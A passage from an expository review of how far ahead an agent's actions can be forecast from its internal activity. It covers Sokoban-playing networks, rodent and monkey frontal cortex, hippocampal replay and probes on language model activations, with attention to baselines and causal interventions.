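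The grid version had four subgoals, each a pair of colored cells to visit in order. The researchers trained linear probes to identify the expert's current subgoal from the network's activity at a single moment. Accuracy was about 30 percent in the early layers and rose to about 50 percent around the middle layers, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The probes gave more weight to the correct subgoal as the expert's trip went on and the network had more evidence.

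Training the probes required subgoal labels, which the researchers had because they designed the tasks. Someone studying an unfamiliar agent would first have to discover its subgoals. The network was inferring the expert's subgoal from what the expert saw and did, and an observer with the same recording could try to do the same. The probes should therefore be compared with a good forecaster that has the same recording, rather than with guessing.

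The same network can also act, by carrying out its own predictions. To steer it, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a matrix U for each subgoal and used it to change the activity h at one layer:

h ← h + Uh

They left the rest of the network unchanged. When they switched these matrices on in the right order, the networks completed longer sequences of subgoals, in orders not seen in training, with a high success rate.

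Steering worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal from the middle layers through the last. The best place to read a subgoal may not be the best place to change it. The researchers trained each matrix to produce the desired behavior, so success shows that the network can follow a subgoal supplied in this way. It's weaker evidence that the network uses the signal the probes found when it isn't being steered.

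Kobayashi and colleagues then removed the need for labels by adding a second network that reads the first one's activity, generates the steering matrices and determines when to switch between them. Its switches lined up almost perfectly with the experts' changes of subgoal. When both networks were trained together from the start, the second usually switched only once, at the beginning. This suggests that the first network had already learned to divide trips into subgoals, by learning to predict actions, before the second was added. But during training the second network had access to the entire recording, including what happened next, so it was dividing up completed trips, which is easier than predicting the next change.

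The researchers also tested whether the second network's internal codes worked in new situations. They collected codes that had been active when the robot reached a particular color, then switched one on partway through a new trip. The robot reached the intended color on 36 percent of trips, compared with 23 percent without the code. For a pair of colors that had never appeared in that order in training, the figures were 24 and 10 percent. The codes clearly influenced where the robot went, but an observer who used the active code to predict which color the robot would reach would have been wrong on most trips.

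## How to score a forecast of an agent's actions

An observer who relied on Kobayashi and colleagues' codes would have named the wrong color on most trips. Those forecasts can still be useful if observers without the codes do worse. Choosing that comparison is a large part of scoring a forecast, because almost any reading of an agent's activity looks valuable against a weak enough baseline.

### What a forecast has to beat

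Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent on a grid pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Any forecaster that has seen the game played will beat random guessing, which gets the next action right one time in five and the next five actions all right one time in 3,125.

The chance rate can be easy to get wrong. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used matched pairs of puzzles with different correct answers to test whether a language model's activity contained information about a path it had not chosen. A decoder that always gives different answers to the two puzzles in a pair gets both right half the time without any information about the path. Sion therefore dropped the threshold of one in four, which is the chance rate for two independent guesses.

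A stronger baseline uses the agent's habits. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to repair software. Without an explicit plan, the agents fell back on workflows they had absorbed in training. Someone who knew the usual workflow could probably forecast a good part of such a run without reading the model's internal activity. A baseline can also use elapsed time. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) studies how the trace of a plan fades from a language model's internal activity, and compares its probe with a baseline that uses only the number of steps passed, since that number alone predicts much of the fading.

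The observation-only predictor is usually harder to beat. It receives the agent's current observation and is trained on the same recordings as the forecaster that reads the agent's activity. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a text-only baseline accounted for much of the apparent evidence that a language model had made its decision before it began to reason. If an agent's activity depends only on its current observation, the activity contains no information that the observation lacks. Reading the activity can still help, because the agent's network may have already computed something that the predictor would otherwise have to learn to compute.

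The last baseline for the forecast is a simulation. The observer trains a model of the agent's world, puts a copy of the agent in it and watches what the copy does. This requires a copy that the observer can run in invented situations, which nobody has for a rat, but it doesn't require understanding the agent's activity.

### Four agents in Sokoban

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared these approaches on four kinds of agent they had trained to play Sokoban. They tried to predict each agent's next five actions and whether it would step on a marked blue square within five steps. The basic predictor was a deep network that took the board and the agent's current action as input and learned from 50,000 recorded steps. A second version also received part of the agent's inner state. For the agents that plan explicitly, this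 included rollouts, which are sequences of moves the agent had simulated.

| Agent | How it chooses | Inner state the predictor received | Help with actions | Help with the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches a learned model of the game | The rollout its search visited most | Large | Large |
| Thinker | Plans in a learned model | All its rollouts | Large | Large |
| DRC | Recurrent network with no explicit model | Hidden activity | Moderate | None |
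| IMPALA | Network that shows no sign of planning | Activity in the last convolutional layer | Smaller | None |

For MuZero, access to the plan raised the share of forecasts with all five actions correct from 40 to 87 percent, eliminating more than three-quarters of the errors. The important comparison is with the 40 percent achieved without the plan, since that is already 1,250 times the chance rate.

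This is good evidence that an explicit plan improves a forecast, but MuZero's designers built it to produce an explicit plan, so the observer didn't have to find the plan in the agent's hidden activity or interpret it. With DRC and IMPALA the observer had to do both, and the gains were much smaller. Chung and colleagues suggest that hidden activity didn't help with forecasts about the blue square because these agents probably ignored the square.

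Simulation did very well when the learned model of the game was accurate. Simulation-based forecasts for DRC and IMPALA were better than plan-based forecasts for MuZero and Thinker. This shows that an observer with a good model of the game and a copy of the agent may have little need to examine the agent's internals. Because the comparison is across different agents, it doesn't show that simulating MuZero would beat reading its plan.

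The researchers then made the model worse by using a smaller one, making the game partly random, and hiding part of the game's state. Forecasts from inner states generally lost less accuracy than forecasts from simulation. Chung and colleagues attribute this to how the agents learn. MuZero and Thinker learn to act using an imperfect model and adapt to its flaws, while DRC and IMPALA have never had to deal with a flawed copy of the game. A forecaster outside a laboratory will seldom have an accurate model of everything the agent might encounter, so these settings are probably closer to practice.

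Later work on DRC suggests that its actions at numbered future steps were an awkward target for prediction. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on all the activity in a layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes were only slightly better than probes given the board. Much smaller probes did far better at predicting, for each square, whether the agent would enter it again and from which direction. DRC seems to organize its plan by place rather than by time step, so its activity may show that it will push a box to the right from some square without showing when. Chung and colleagues' deep predictor could in principle have converted a plan organized by place into one organized by time step, but it had to learn how from 50,000 steps.

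Other researchers have predicted further ahead from an agent's behavior alone. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes ROTE, a method that writes programs to reproduce an agent's observed behavior. In one test, given 20 steps of an agent's behavior, ROTE predicted the agent's next 10 actions in a new environment. Such a method is a stronger version of the habit baseline, and a forecaster that uses the agent's internal activity should have to beat it too.

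### From five steps to fifty

If each step of a forecast is right with probability p, and errors are independent, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. So if all five steps are right 87 percent of the time, p is 0.87^(1/5), or about 97.3 percent. The table extends both MuZero results this way.

| Forecaster | Per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the plan | 97.3% | 87% | 76% | 50% | 25% |
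| Without the plan | 83.3% | 40% | 16% | 1% | 0.01% |

To be entirely right 87 percent of the time over fifty steps, a forecaster would need to be right on 99.7 percent of steps.

Errors are rarely independent, though. Suppose a forecaster predicts trips of fifty steps. On nine trips out of ten it identifies the agent's hallway and gets every move right, and on the tenth it gets every move wrong. It is right on 90 percent of steps and gets all fifty right on 90 percent of trips. If its errors were independent, the same accuracy per step would get all fifty right on only 0.5 percent of trips. A forecaster that gets worse with distance, however, will do worse than the table's figures. The 25 percent is therefore only a rough guide to what Chung and colleagues would have found at fifty steps, which is further than they tested.

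Simulations have their own version of the problem, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and suppose that a small difference between two states can grow by a factor of up to L at each step. After H steps, the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

which matches the growth rate in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With L = 1.1, the limit is about 6ε after five steps and 1,164ε after fifty. With L = 0.9, it never reaches 10ε, so a small error does not always ruin a long simulation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that planners may exploit a model's errors and choose routes that would never work in reality. A flawed simulation could therefore be especially misleading about an agent that plans inside it.

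### Predicting a destination when the moves are uncertain

Suppose the agent in Sutton and colleagues' four rooms is heading for a hallway five cells to the right and five cells down, with no walls in between. There are 252 shortest routes. If the agent is equally likely to take any of them, an observer who knows the destination has only a 0.4 percent chance of guessing the intended route. The agent also slips on one move in three, so even someone who knew every intended move would predict all ten cells correctly on fewer than 2 percent of trips. But the agent corrects its slips and still reaches the hallway, so the forecast "it will leave by the east hallway" can be right even when a forecast of each move is wrong.

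*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) studied simulated agents that had to manage their energy and avoid threats. The agents' early activity predicted whether a run would eventually succeed better than it predicted specific near-term events, such as the next contact with a threat.

A coarse forecast is easier only if the agent cares about the predicted event, or about something closely tied to it. An agent that keeps correcting its course toward a hallway will predictably arrive there. Whether it will cross the blue square is harder to predict, because it isn't steering toward the square.

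Coarse forecasts also face easier guesses. If there are two hallways and the agent uses them equally often, guessing is right half the time. One way to put forecasts of different kinds on the same scale is to measure the share of the baseline's errors that the forecast removes:

skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The MuZero forecast scores (0.87 − 0.40)/0.60, or 0.78, about the same as the 0.80 for predicting the right hallway 90 percent of the time. The forecast also needs a deadline. An event with a 5 percent chance of happening at each step will happen within five steps 23 percent of the time and within fifty steps 92 percent of the time, so an observer who always predicts "within fifty steps" will look very accurate.

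### How a forecast can look better than it is

A powerful probe may work out the plan itself. Given a Sokoban board, a large enough network could learn to solve the puzzle and predict the solution, even if the agent's activity contained only a copy of the board. Hewitt and Liang proposed a partial check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained the same probe on a control task with random labels, which it can learn only by memorizing, and defined

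selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes stayed at 50 percent accuracy on a task about whether a count is odd or even, while the real probes were almost perfect. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe with low selectivity may have relied on spurious features.

High selectivity isn't enough to validate a forecast, because a probe that has learned to solve Sokoban itself will also do well on real futures and badly on random labels, which follow no rule it could compute. A better control trains an equally powerful probe on the board instead of the agent's activity. Bush and colleagues did this with probes that took one square at a time as input. Averaged over the five possible answers for where the agent would step (four directions and "never"), the probe on the agent's last layer had an F1 of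 0.85, and the one on the board had 0.23. F1 combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual cases that the probe caught. When the probes also received the eight surrounding squares, the scores were 0.90 and 0.46. The board probe's score doubled but was still far lower, so the agent had evidently computed something that the board probe could not. The gap also shrank from 0.62 to 0.44, which shows that the size of the apparent advantage depends on how much of the board the baseline probe is given.

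Another check is to vary the size of the probe, since a probe that is solving the puzzle itself should do better when it is larger. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in grid worlds, a two-layer probe beat a four-layer one after the language model had reasoned.

Test boards can also be too similar to training boards. Two boards one step apart in the same game are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a predictor can succeed by remembering how that game went. Chung and colleagues tested their predictors on separate levels, and *Plans Fade Fast* held out whole tasks, 16 of 80 at a time. In a grid game, a rotated or mirrored copy of a training level should count as the same level.

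Easy stretches are harder to notice because they don't involve any mistake in the data. For example, nine out of ten steps in a building might lie in corridors with only one sensible move, and the tenth at a junction with two equally likely exits. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's plan would predict 95 percent of steps correctly, and one who knows the plan perfectly would predict 100 percent, which looks like a small improvement. Over fifty steps with five junctions, however, the first observer would get the whole route right 3 percent of the time, and the second would always get it right. Accuracy at the junctions is therefore worth reporting separately.

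A simple guess can score well when most cases in a dataset are alike. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) points out that a popular driving dataset has many straight stretches, where predicting that the car will keep its current speed and direction is often enough to score well. Bush and colleagues' small board probe reached an F1 of 0.90 for squares the agent would never enter again, mainly by labeling nearly every square "never". It scored 0 for three of the four directions.

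A forecaster may also get credit for recognizing an action already in progress. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had language models control a robot and a simulated human doing household tasks together, and asked each to predict the other's next action. When the researchers stopped counting the partner's current action as a correct answer, accuracy on the type of action fell by 16 percentage points, or more than a third.

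MuZero searches again at every step, so it may abandon the plan the observer has just read. This could account for some of the remaining 13 percent of errors, and it should matter more over fifty steps than over five. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) checked whether language model agents carried out the steps of their written plans in order. The agents did so in 12 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. For one model on a web-browsing benchmark, the figure fell from 73 percent for the shortest plans to 6 percent for plans of more than ten steps. Some of that fall is due to compounding, since one missing step was enough to fail the check.

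An observer can handle an agent's replanning by rereading its plan at each step. This produces a series of short forecasts, which may be very useful for stopping the agent in time, but their accuracy is little evidence of how far ahead anyone could have predicted its actions. A fifty-step forecast has to be complete before the agent takes the first step.

### What an intervention adds

A signal can be useful to a forecaster even if the agent ignores it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, discusses evidence that probes can find properties a network learned incidentally and doesn't need for its task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) identified features that probes relied on and then altered those features. Many of these alterations changed the probe's output without changing the model's behavior.

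If a forecast relies on a signal that only correlates with the agent's decision, that correlation may disappear in a new building or after more training, and the forecast will then fail without warning. A signal the agent uses to make the decision should be more dependable, though retraining can change that too.

To test whether a signal can influence an agent's choice, a researcher can change the agent's activity from indicating "east hallway" to indicating "south hallway", leave everything else alone, and see whether the agent goes south. Any large enough disturbance will make an agent behave differently, but going to the south hallway is much more specific evidence than getting lost. The researcher should therefore name the expected result in advance and compare it with the result of a random change of the same size. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and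 colleagues (2025) found that changes based on probes for box pushes redirected a Sokoban agent 83 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for changes based on probes for its own movements.

Another test is to remove a signal, but a negative result is hard to interpret. If the researcher deletes the direction in the activity that a probe uses and the agent still goes east, the agent may never have used the information, or it may have another copy. *Refit the Probe* therefore argues that deleting a single direction can't show whether the agent needs the information. Training a new probe after the deletion can reveal whether the information is still there.

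Even a successful intervention doesn't establish that the signal is good for forecasting. The researcher may have made the signal stronger than it ever is naturally, or other signals may usually outweigh it.

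## Reading plans directly in frontal cortex and in game-playing agents

For the random walker at A in the six-state building, the successor representation has an entry of 1.45 for D, and only 0.135 of that comes from being at D on step two. An observer predicting where the agent will be on step two would do better with a code that represents each step separately. One group of neurons, or slot, would represent the agent's position one step from now, another its position two steps from now, and so on, and each slot could represent any state.

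For the agent that walks from A through C and D to E, the first three slots would hold C, D and E. If the agent sometimes went to F instead of E, the third slot would show which one it was heading for once it had settled on a route, which the agent's SR row would not. Until the agent settles on a route, each slot may hold a mixture of states.

### Mouse neurons that fire at a fixed lag

The best evidence for something like this in rodents comes from the medial frontal cortex. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained 13 mice in a maze made of a three-by-three grid of platforms joined by bridges. Four of the platforms gave water in a fixed, repeating order. Each new task moved the rewards but kept the four-reward loop. On the first round of a new task, experienced mice went straight from the fourth reward back to the first more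 often than chance, although they had never made that trip for those rewards.

The researchers recorded from seven of the mice. About three-quarters of the neurons responded to the mouse's progress toward the next reward, whatever the distance. A neuron that fired halfway to one reward also tended to fire halfway to the others.

Some of these neurons also fired at a fixed lag after a particular step (a place combined with a stage of progress). One neuron fired about three rewards after the mouse collected water at platform 6, wherever the mouse was. In a loop of four rewards, three rewards after the last visit is one reward before the next, so the same activity signals that platform 6 is coming up. Other neurons fired at different lags after different steps. Together, these neurons could represent the entire loop at every moment, including the route between rewards.

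Many neurons did not fit this description closely. El-Gaby and colleagues estimated each neuron's step and lag from some tasks and tested the estimate on a task they had left out. Among neurons tuned to one part of the loop, 39 percent kept their lag, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. When neurons that fire at the step itself were excluded, 36 percent did.

Because the loop repeats, a memory of the last round looks just like a plan for the next one. Variation from round to round was used to separate them. If a neuron fired more than usual at its own lag, the mouse was more likely to return to that neuron's step, up to tens of seconds later. This held after controlling for the mouse's choices on the previous ten rounds, and it also held for platforms that gave no water. The neuron's activity at random times, or just before the choice, did not predict a return.

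The result is reliable (p = 0.007 across 131 tasks), but it is a statistical association and doesn't measure how accurately the mouse's moves can be forecast. A mouse that has learned the loop takes nearly the same route each time, so an observer who had watched a few rounds would already predict most of its moves. The horizon is also fairly short, because platforms in this maze are two moves apart on average and a full loop by the shortest routes takes about eight moves. Nobody has yet changed these neurons' activity to see whether the mouse goes somewhere else. El-Gaby and colleagues suggest doing this by using light to control the neurons, which should bias a choice tens of seconds after the stimulation has stopped.

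### Monkeys with slots, and rats without a goal signal

Evidence for slots also comes from monkeys doing tasks without a repeating loop. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which monkeys steered a cursor through a maze to a goal. Before the cursor moved, separate groups of neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex were active for each of the next three movements. One neuron might respond to "right" as the first movement and another to "left" as the second. The primary motor cortex mostly reflected the arm movements the monkey was making.

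In another experiment, monkeys saw three targets light up and had to look at them in the same order after a delay. During the delay, prefrontal activity split into three nearly independent parts, one for each position in the sequence. The monkeys had just seen the sequence, so this is evidence that they remembered it in separate slots. The cursor task is closer to planning, since monkeys in that task saw only the goal and had to work out the moves.

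Donnarumma and colleagues reproduced both patterns with a model that infers all the steps of a plan at once. In the simulated cursor task, the possible movements for each step first compete. The movement chosen for the first step becomes the most active soonest, and then the chosen movements for all three steps stay active together. An observer who read such a network before the competition settled would see several partly active plans.

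By contrast, Böhm and Lee (2020) recorded a broad sample of prefrontal neurons in rats and found no activity specific to the current goal while the rats remembered it through a delay. The rats then had to run to the goal from varying starting points, so remembering a turn or a fixed route would not have been enough.

The rats may have held the goal in another brain region, or in a form that ongoing activity does not reveal. The tasks also differ, since El-Gaby and colleagues' mice had practiced dozens of versions of the same loop, which gave the cortex a fixed structure to fill in. Whatever the explanation, an observer can't assume that an animal's prefrontal cortex will show its destination just because the animal has to remember it.

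### How a network could fill the slots

*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes a network, the spacetime attractor, that computes what should go in each slot. The connections in an attractor network push its activity toward certain stable patterns, and in the spacetime attractor each stable pattern represents a route.

Every neuron stands for being in state s after δ steps, and r(δ, s) is its firing rate. The rates within a slot add up to 1, so the states in it compete. Neurons in neighboring slots excite each other if their states are linked. The network receives the agent's current state as an input to slot 0, and the other slots receive R(δ, s), the reward available in state s after δ steps. Activity settles where

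r(δ, s) ∝ exp(βR(δ, s)) · Σᵤ W(u, s) r(δ − 1, u) · Σᵥ W(s, v) r(δ + 1, v)

W is the table of links, and β sets how much reward matters. The first factor favors rewarding states, the second favors states the agent can reach from the state in the previous slot, and the third favors states that lead to the state in the next slot.

Suppose an agent is at A in the six-state building, with food at E on step three, and the reward is large enough to fix slot 3 at E. Slot 0 holds A. In slots 1 and 2, all six states start out equally active. After one round of updates, slot 1 has 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C, the two neighbors of A. C is higher because it has more links. By the same reasoning, slot 2 has 0.6 for D and 0.4 for F. In the second round, B disappears because it is not linked to D or F, and F disappears because it is not linked to B or C. This leaves the route A, C, D, E. The actual network changes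 more gradually and with some noise, but it eliminates broken routes in the same way.

When the agent moves, the contents of each slot shift to the slot one step nearer the present. The agent can then follow the route without replanning it, and an observer can keep reading what is planned for two steps ahead from the same neurons.

In mazes of 16 cells, on trials of up to six moves, both the spacetime attractor and an SR agent could reach a goal that stayed put during a trial, even if it was in a new place each time. When the goal moved during the trial, the SR agent failed to intercept it. Its values average reward over time, so it cannot represent that food will be in a particular cell on step two and gone by step three. The spacetime attractor gets a separate reward input for each step and finds a route that meets the goal.

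This is partly a comparison between two ways of defining a state. The researchers acknowledge that an SR in which each state is a place at a particular time could also handle rewards that change during a trial. That SR would need a much larger table, with an entry for every pair of place-and-time states.

They also trained ordinary recurrent networks to choose the best moves when every cell had a different reward at every step, and these networks developed slots on their own. The connections between neighboring slots resembled the links of the maze, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for the links of other mazes. Networks trained on easier tasks, with a single fixed or moving goal, did not reliably develop slots. Their activity tended to show whether they would visit a cell at some point, but not when. An agent may therefore plan well without having a slot from which an observer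 could read where it will be at step fifty.

### What the reward input already contains

In a public review of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, one reviewer objected that the reward input may already contain most of the plan, so the network might only be processing a sequence it has received. The input specifies future times as well as places, and the paper leaves open how a brain would calculate it.

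In the six-state example, the input specified E and step three, and the links supplied C and D. Finding C and D is planning, though an easy case of it. But specifying arrival on step three already requires some idea of how far away the food is. This requirement matters more over longer distances. In simulations on a ten-by-ten maze without noise, the hand-built network reliably planned routes of 15 moves and sometimes of 30, but only when its reward input began at the first step on which the agent could reach the goal.

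The objection suggests a baseline for forecasters, which is to calculate the best route from the same reward information and a floor plan, without reading any neurons. Reading the slots would add information where several routes are equally good, or where the agent chooses a worse one.

Another reviewer doubted that the mechanism would still work over longer horizons with more branches, and asked whether the routes would persist without a constant input. The researchers had already found in one simulation of the hand-built network that they would not. When the reward input was switched off after the network had settled on a route, its activity spread out again around the agent's current position.

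### What hippocampal replay reveals

The hippocampus can also represent places the animal is not in. When a rat pauses, its place cells sometimes fire in the same order as they would along a route, but within a fraction of a second. Neuroscientists call this replay. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) found that these sequences often traced the path rats were about to take to a remembered goal.

Replay can also favor the option the animal will not choose. Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer (2019) gave rats a choice between food on one arm of a maze and water on the other, and made them hungry on some days and thirsty on others. The rats mostly chose what they lacked, but their replay shifted toward the other arm. Predicting the rats' next choice from replay would have been less accurate than predicting it from whether they were hungry or thirsty.

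Replay may help prepare the next move, compare options, store old experience or keep rarely used routes in memory. It is also harder to read than a slot code. El-Gaby and colleagues note that in hippocampal sequences, the same cell represents a place whether the animal is there now or will be later. The order of firing gives the route, but an observer still has to determine whether that route is a plan.

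### A Sokoban agent that marks its plan on the board

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial agent and change any of them. The main test case for reading plans is DRC, the recurrent network in Chung and colleagues' comparison. It learned Sokoban from reward alone, without an explicit model of the game. The version that Bush and colleagues studied has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight board, so its activity is laid out like the board.

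Besides the probes for where the agent would step, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would push a box off each square, and in which direction. The correct answers depend on the rest of the game, so the researchers could determine them only after it ended. The smallest probes took the 32 numbers for one square as input and had 160 adjustable weights, too few to solve the puzzle themselves.

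The probes predicted box pushes even better than the agent's own steps. For box pushes, the probe on the network's middle layer had an F1 score of 0.93, averaged over the five possible answers. The same kind of probe given only the contents of the square scored 0.25. When both were also given the eight surrounding squares, the scores were 0.95 and 0.52. The neighbors barely helped the probe on the network, so the network must store the answer for each square at that square.

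### Watching the plan form

Together, the probes' outputs form arrows across the board that mostly connect each box to a target. Bush and colleagues tracked these arrows from one pass through the network to the next and found that paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once.

In one level, the agent's first plan was to push a box down a corridor by the shortest route, but the box would then have blocked the agent's way to the side it needed to push from. Within a few passes, the arrows had changed to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the agent reassigned boxes to different targets.

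These examples were selected from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, but there is also evidence from averages over 1,000 games. The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each game, which gave it 15 extra passes. Over those passes, the arrows became steadily better at predicting what the agent later did.

They also built levels with a corridor that the agent would block if it made the most obvious push. Solving these requires the plan to extend back from the far end of the corridor to its entrance. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of standing still to do so when it was 14 squares long. In the long corridors illustrated, the arrows for the first move were wrong until the path from the far end reached the entrance. An observer who read the plan at the outset would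 have correctly predicted the mistake of an agent that had to move at once, but not the behavior of one that had extra time to plan.

When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the game had begun, the agent found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent changed its plan in three of the five illustrated levels and kept the old route in the other two. Reading the plan is especially useful in those two levels, because an observer who assumed the agent would play well would wrongly predict the shortcut.

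### Making the agent carry out a different plan

To test whether the agent uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then changed its activity to mark the short route as "never" and to add an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size to its activity.

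| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Same, with random patterns | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Same, with random patterns | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can make it less attractive. Their success varied widely between patterns. The arrows still did much better, and produced the specific behavior the researchers had specified in advance. After the change, the probes also showed a new plan along the long route, including squares the researchers had not altered.

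Another test used 200 levels with a corridor that the agent would normally block. The agent solved none of them without extra time. Adding an arrow that showed it entering the corridor or pushing the box out of the way let it solve levels without that time. The arrow apparently supplied a conclusion the agent would otherwise have needed several more passes to reach.

### Box moves fifty steps ahead

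*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network of the same design on much harder levels. A probe for box directions identified more than 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This is the longest horizon so far for a plan that researchers have also shown to affect behavior.

The 50-step figure measures how often the plan already contained a box move 50 steps before it took place. It doesn't penalize arrows for moves that never took place. The F1 score, which does, was 86 percent for box directions over all future steps and 72 percent for the agent's own directions. The arrows also don't show when a move will happen, so they don't forecast the next 50 moves in order. Because the researchers left out the first five steps of each game, while the plan was still forming, only games of more than 50 steps could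 contribute to the figure.

Timing is hard to predict partly because the agent sometimes walks in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues found that circling gives the network time to plan, although each step incurs a small penalty. At the start of a circle, the box probe's F1 score was 51 percent, compared with 68 percent at matching moments in other games. The plan then grew by about two squares per step, compared with 1.4 at other times. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a game eliminated about three-quarters of the circles in the first five steps. An observer who sees an incomplete plan might therefore predict a delay, even without knowing what the agent will do afterward.

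The interventions were less successful on these levels. On average, changing the arrow for a box redirected it in 49 percent of cases. The 83 percent given earlier comes from a more generous count, in which the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Much of the difference arises because the agent did not push boxes where they would get stuck. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

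When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the arrow for the agent's own next step, it worked in only 7 percent of cases, although similar arrows worked at least 90 percent of the time for Bush and colleagues. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the agent's current square. Bush and colleagues also marked every square of the short route as "never", and without that part, their success at redirecting the agent's walk fell sharply. The network probably plans mainly in terms of boxes and works out the agent's steps from them, so changing a single step has little effect while the box plan stays the same.

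Two other probes made good predictions from signals that the agent does not appear to use to guide its actions. One predicted which box the agent would move next, with an F1 score of 74 percent, and the other predicted the next target, with an F1 score of 54 percent. Changing the corresponding activity affected the agent in only about 5 percent of cases.

### Whether the network searches

Bush and colleagues describe the network as searching by proposing plans, evaluating them and replacing the bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues were less sure, because they looked for a signal of how good each plan was and for several complete plans held at the same time, and found neither. The thinking time a level required was also unrelated to the amount of work a standard search program needed to solve it.

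Taufeeque and colleagues later studied the network's connections and explained how plans could change without any such comparison. They traced the arrows to particular channels of the network, each of which represents one direction of pushing. High activity in a channel at a given square means that a box there will go in that channel's direction. The connections between channels encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has part of a model of the game, though it wasn't given one. These connections extend a path one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target.

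The activity becomes negative at an obstacle. The same connections carry this negative value back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can grow in their place. This lets the network back out of a dead end without scoring complete plans against each other. Arrows near an obstacle may therefore be about to disappear, and anyone reading an unfinished plan should take this into account.

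Another experiment from the earlier study shows how much of the agent's skill is in this part of the network. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the layers that choose the action with simple probes for the next move, so that the network could play on boards of any size. It then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions, including some with more than four boxes. This success rate is low, but the original network could not take these levels as input.

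### Position 50 to 100 steps ahead in ForageWorld

Sokoban has a small board, a fixed set of targets and nothing hidden. ForageWorld, a simulated arena from 2025, is closer to an animal's situation. Agents search a large area for patches of food that run out, avoid predators and see only their surroundings. The agents are recurrent networks without an explicit world model, and a decoder could predict their position 50 to 100 steps ahead from their network activity.

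That range is longer than in Sokoban, but it needs a different kind of baseline, because an agent that moves one cell at a time can't get far. Suppose an agent with no plan wanders at random in an open square arena with 50 cells on each side. It will typically be about seven cells from where it started after 50 steps, and about ten after 100. Predicting that it will stay where it is accounts for about 88 percent of the variance in its position at 50 steps and 76 percent at 100. An agent that stops to eat will move even less, so a network that stores only the agent's current position could appear to encode its position many steps ahead.

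Training also directly pushed the network to store position, because it included an added objective of predicting position. Successful decoding is therefore partly a sign that the training worked, as with the maps in agents trained on temporal proximity. Training the same agent without the added objective would show how much of the signal depends on it.

A test that controlled for slow movement would predict the agent's displacement instead of its position, and would compare the decoder with a stronger baseline given the agent's current position, its recent path and where it has found food before. The test would be most informative when the agent leaves an exhausted patch and several others are at similar distances. If the decoder could predict from the agent's activity which patch it would reach 50 steps later, and the baseline could not, neither slow movement nor a good sense of position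 could explain the result.

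## How far ahead language models' activations reveal what they will do

Unlike a Sokoban agent, a language model can write out its plan before it acts. Reading its activations is therefore useful only if they predict its actions better or earlier than the written plan does. So far, researchers have used activations to predict what a model will do a few words or moves ahead, and to make rough predictions of outcomes further ahead.

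### Answers that appear at the end of the reasoning

Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before their final answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict the next eight tokens, the length of the reasoning and the final answer from a model's activations at a single token. They tested this on 12 kinds of problem with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and a smaller model that they had trained on these problems to reason more directly.

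In one problem, the model must determine whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The list fixes the answer before the model writes anything. But when the smaller model had counted all but the last digit in writing, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.51, close to chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. In another problem, the model must determine whether two points lie on the same loop of a graph. The answer became readable only once the text had traced a complete path or loop.

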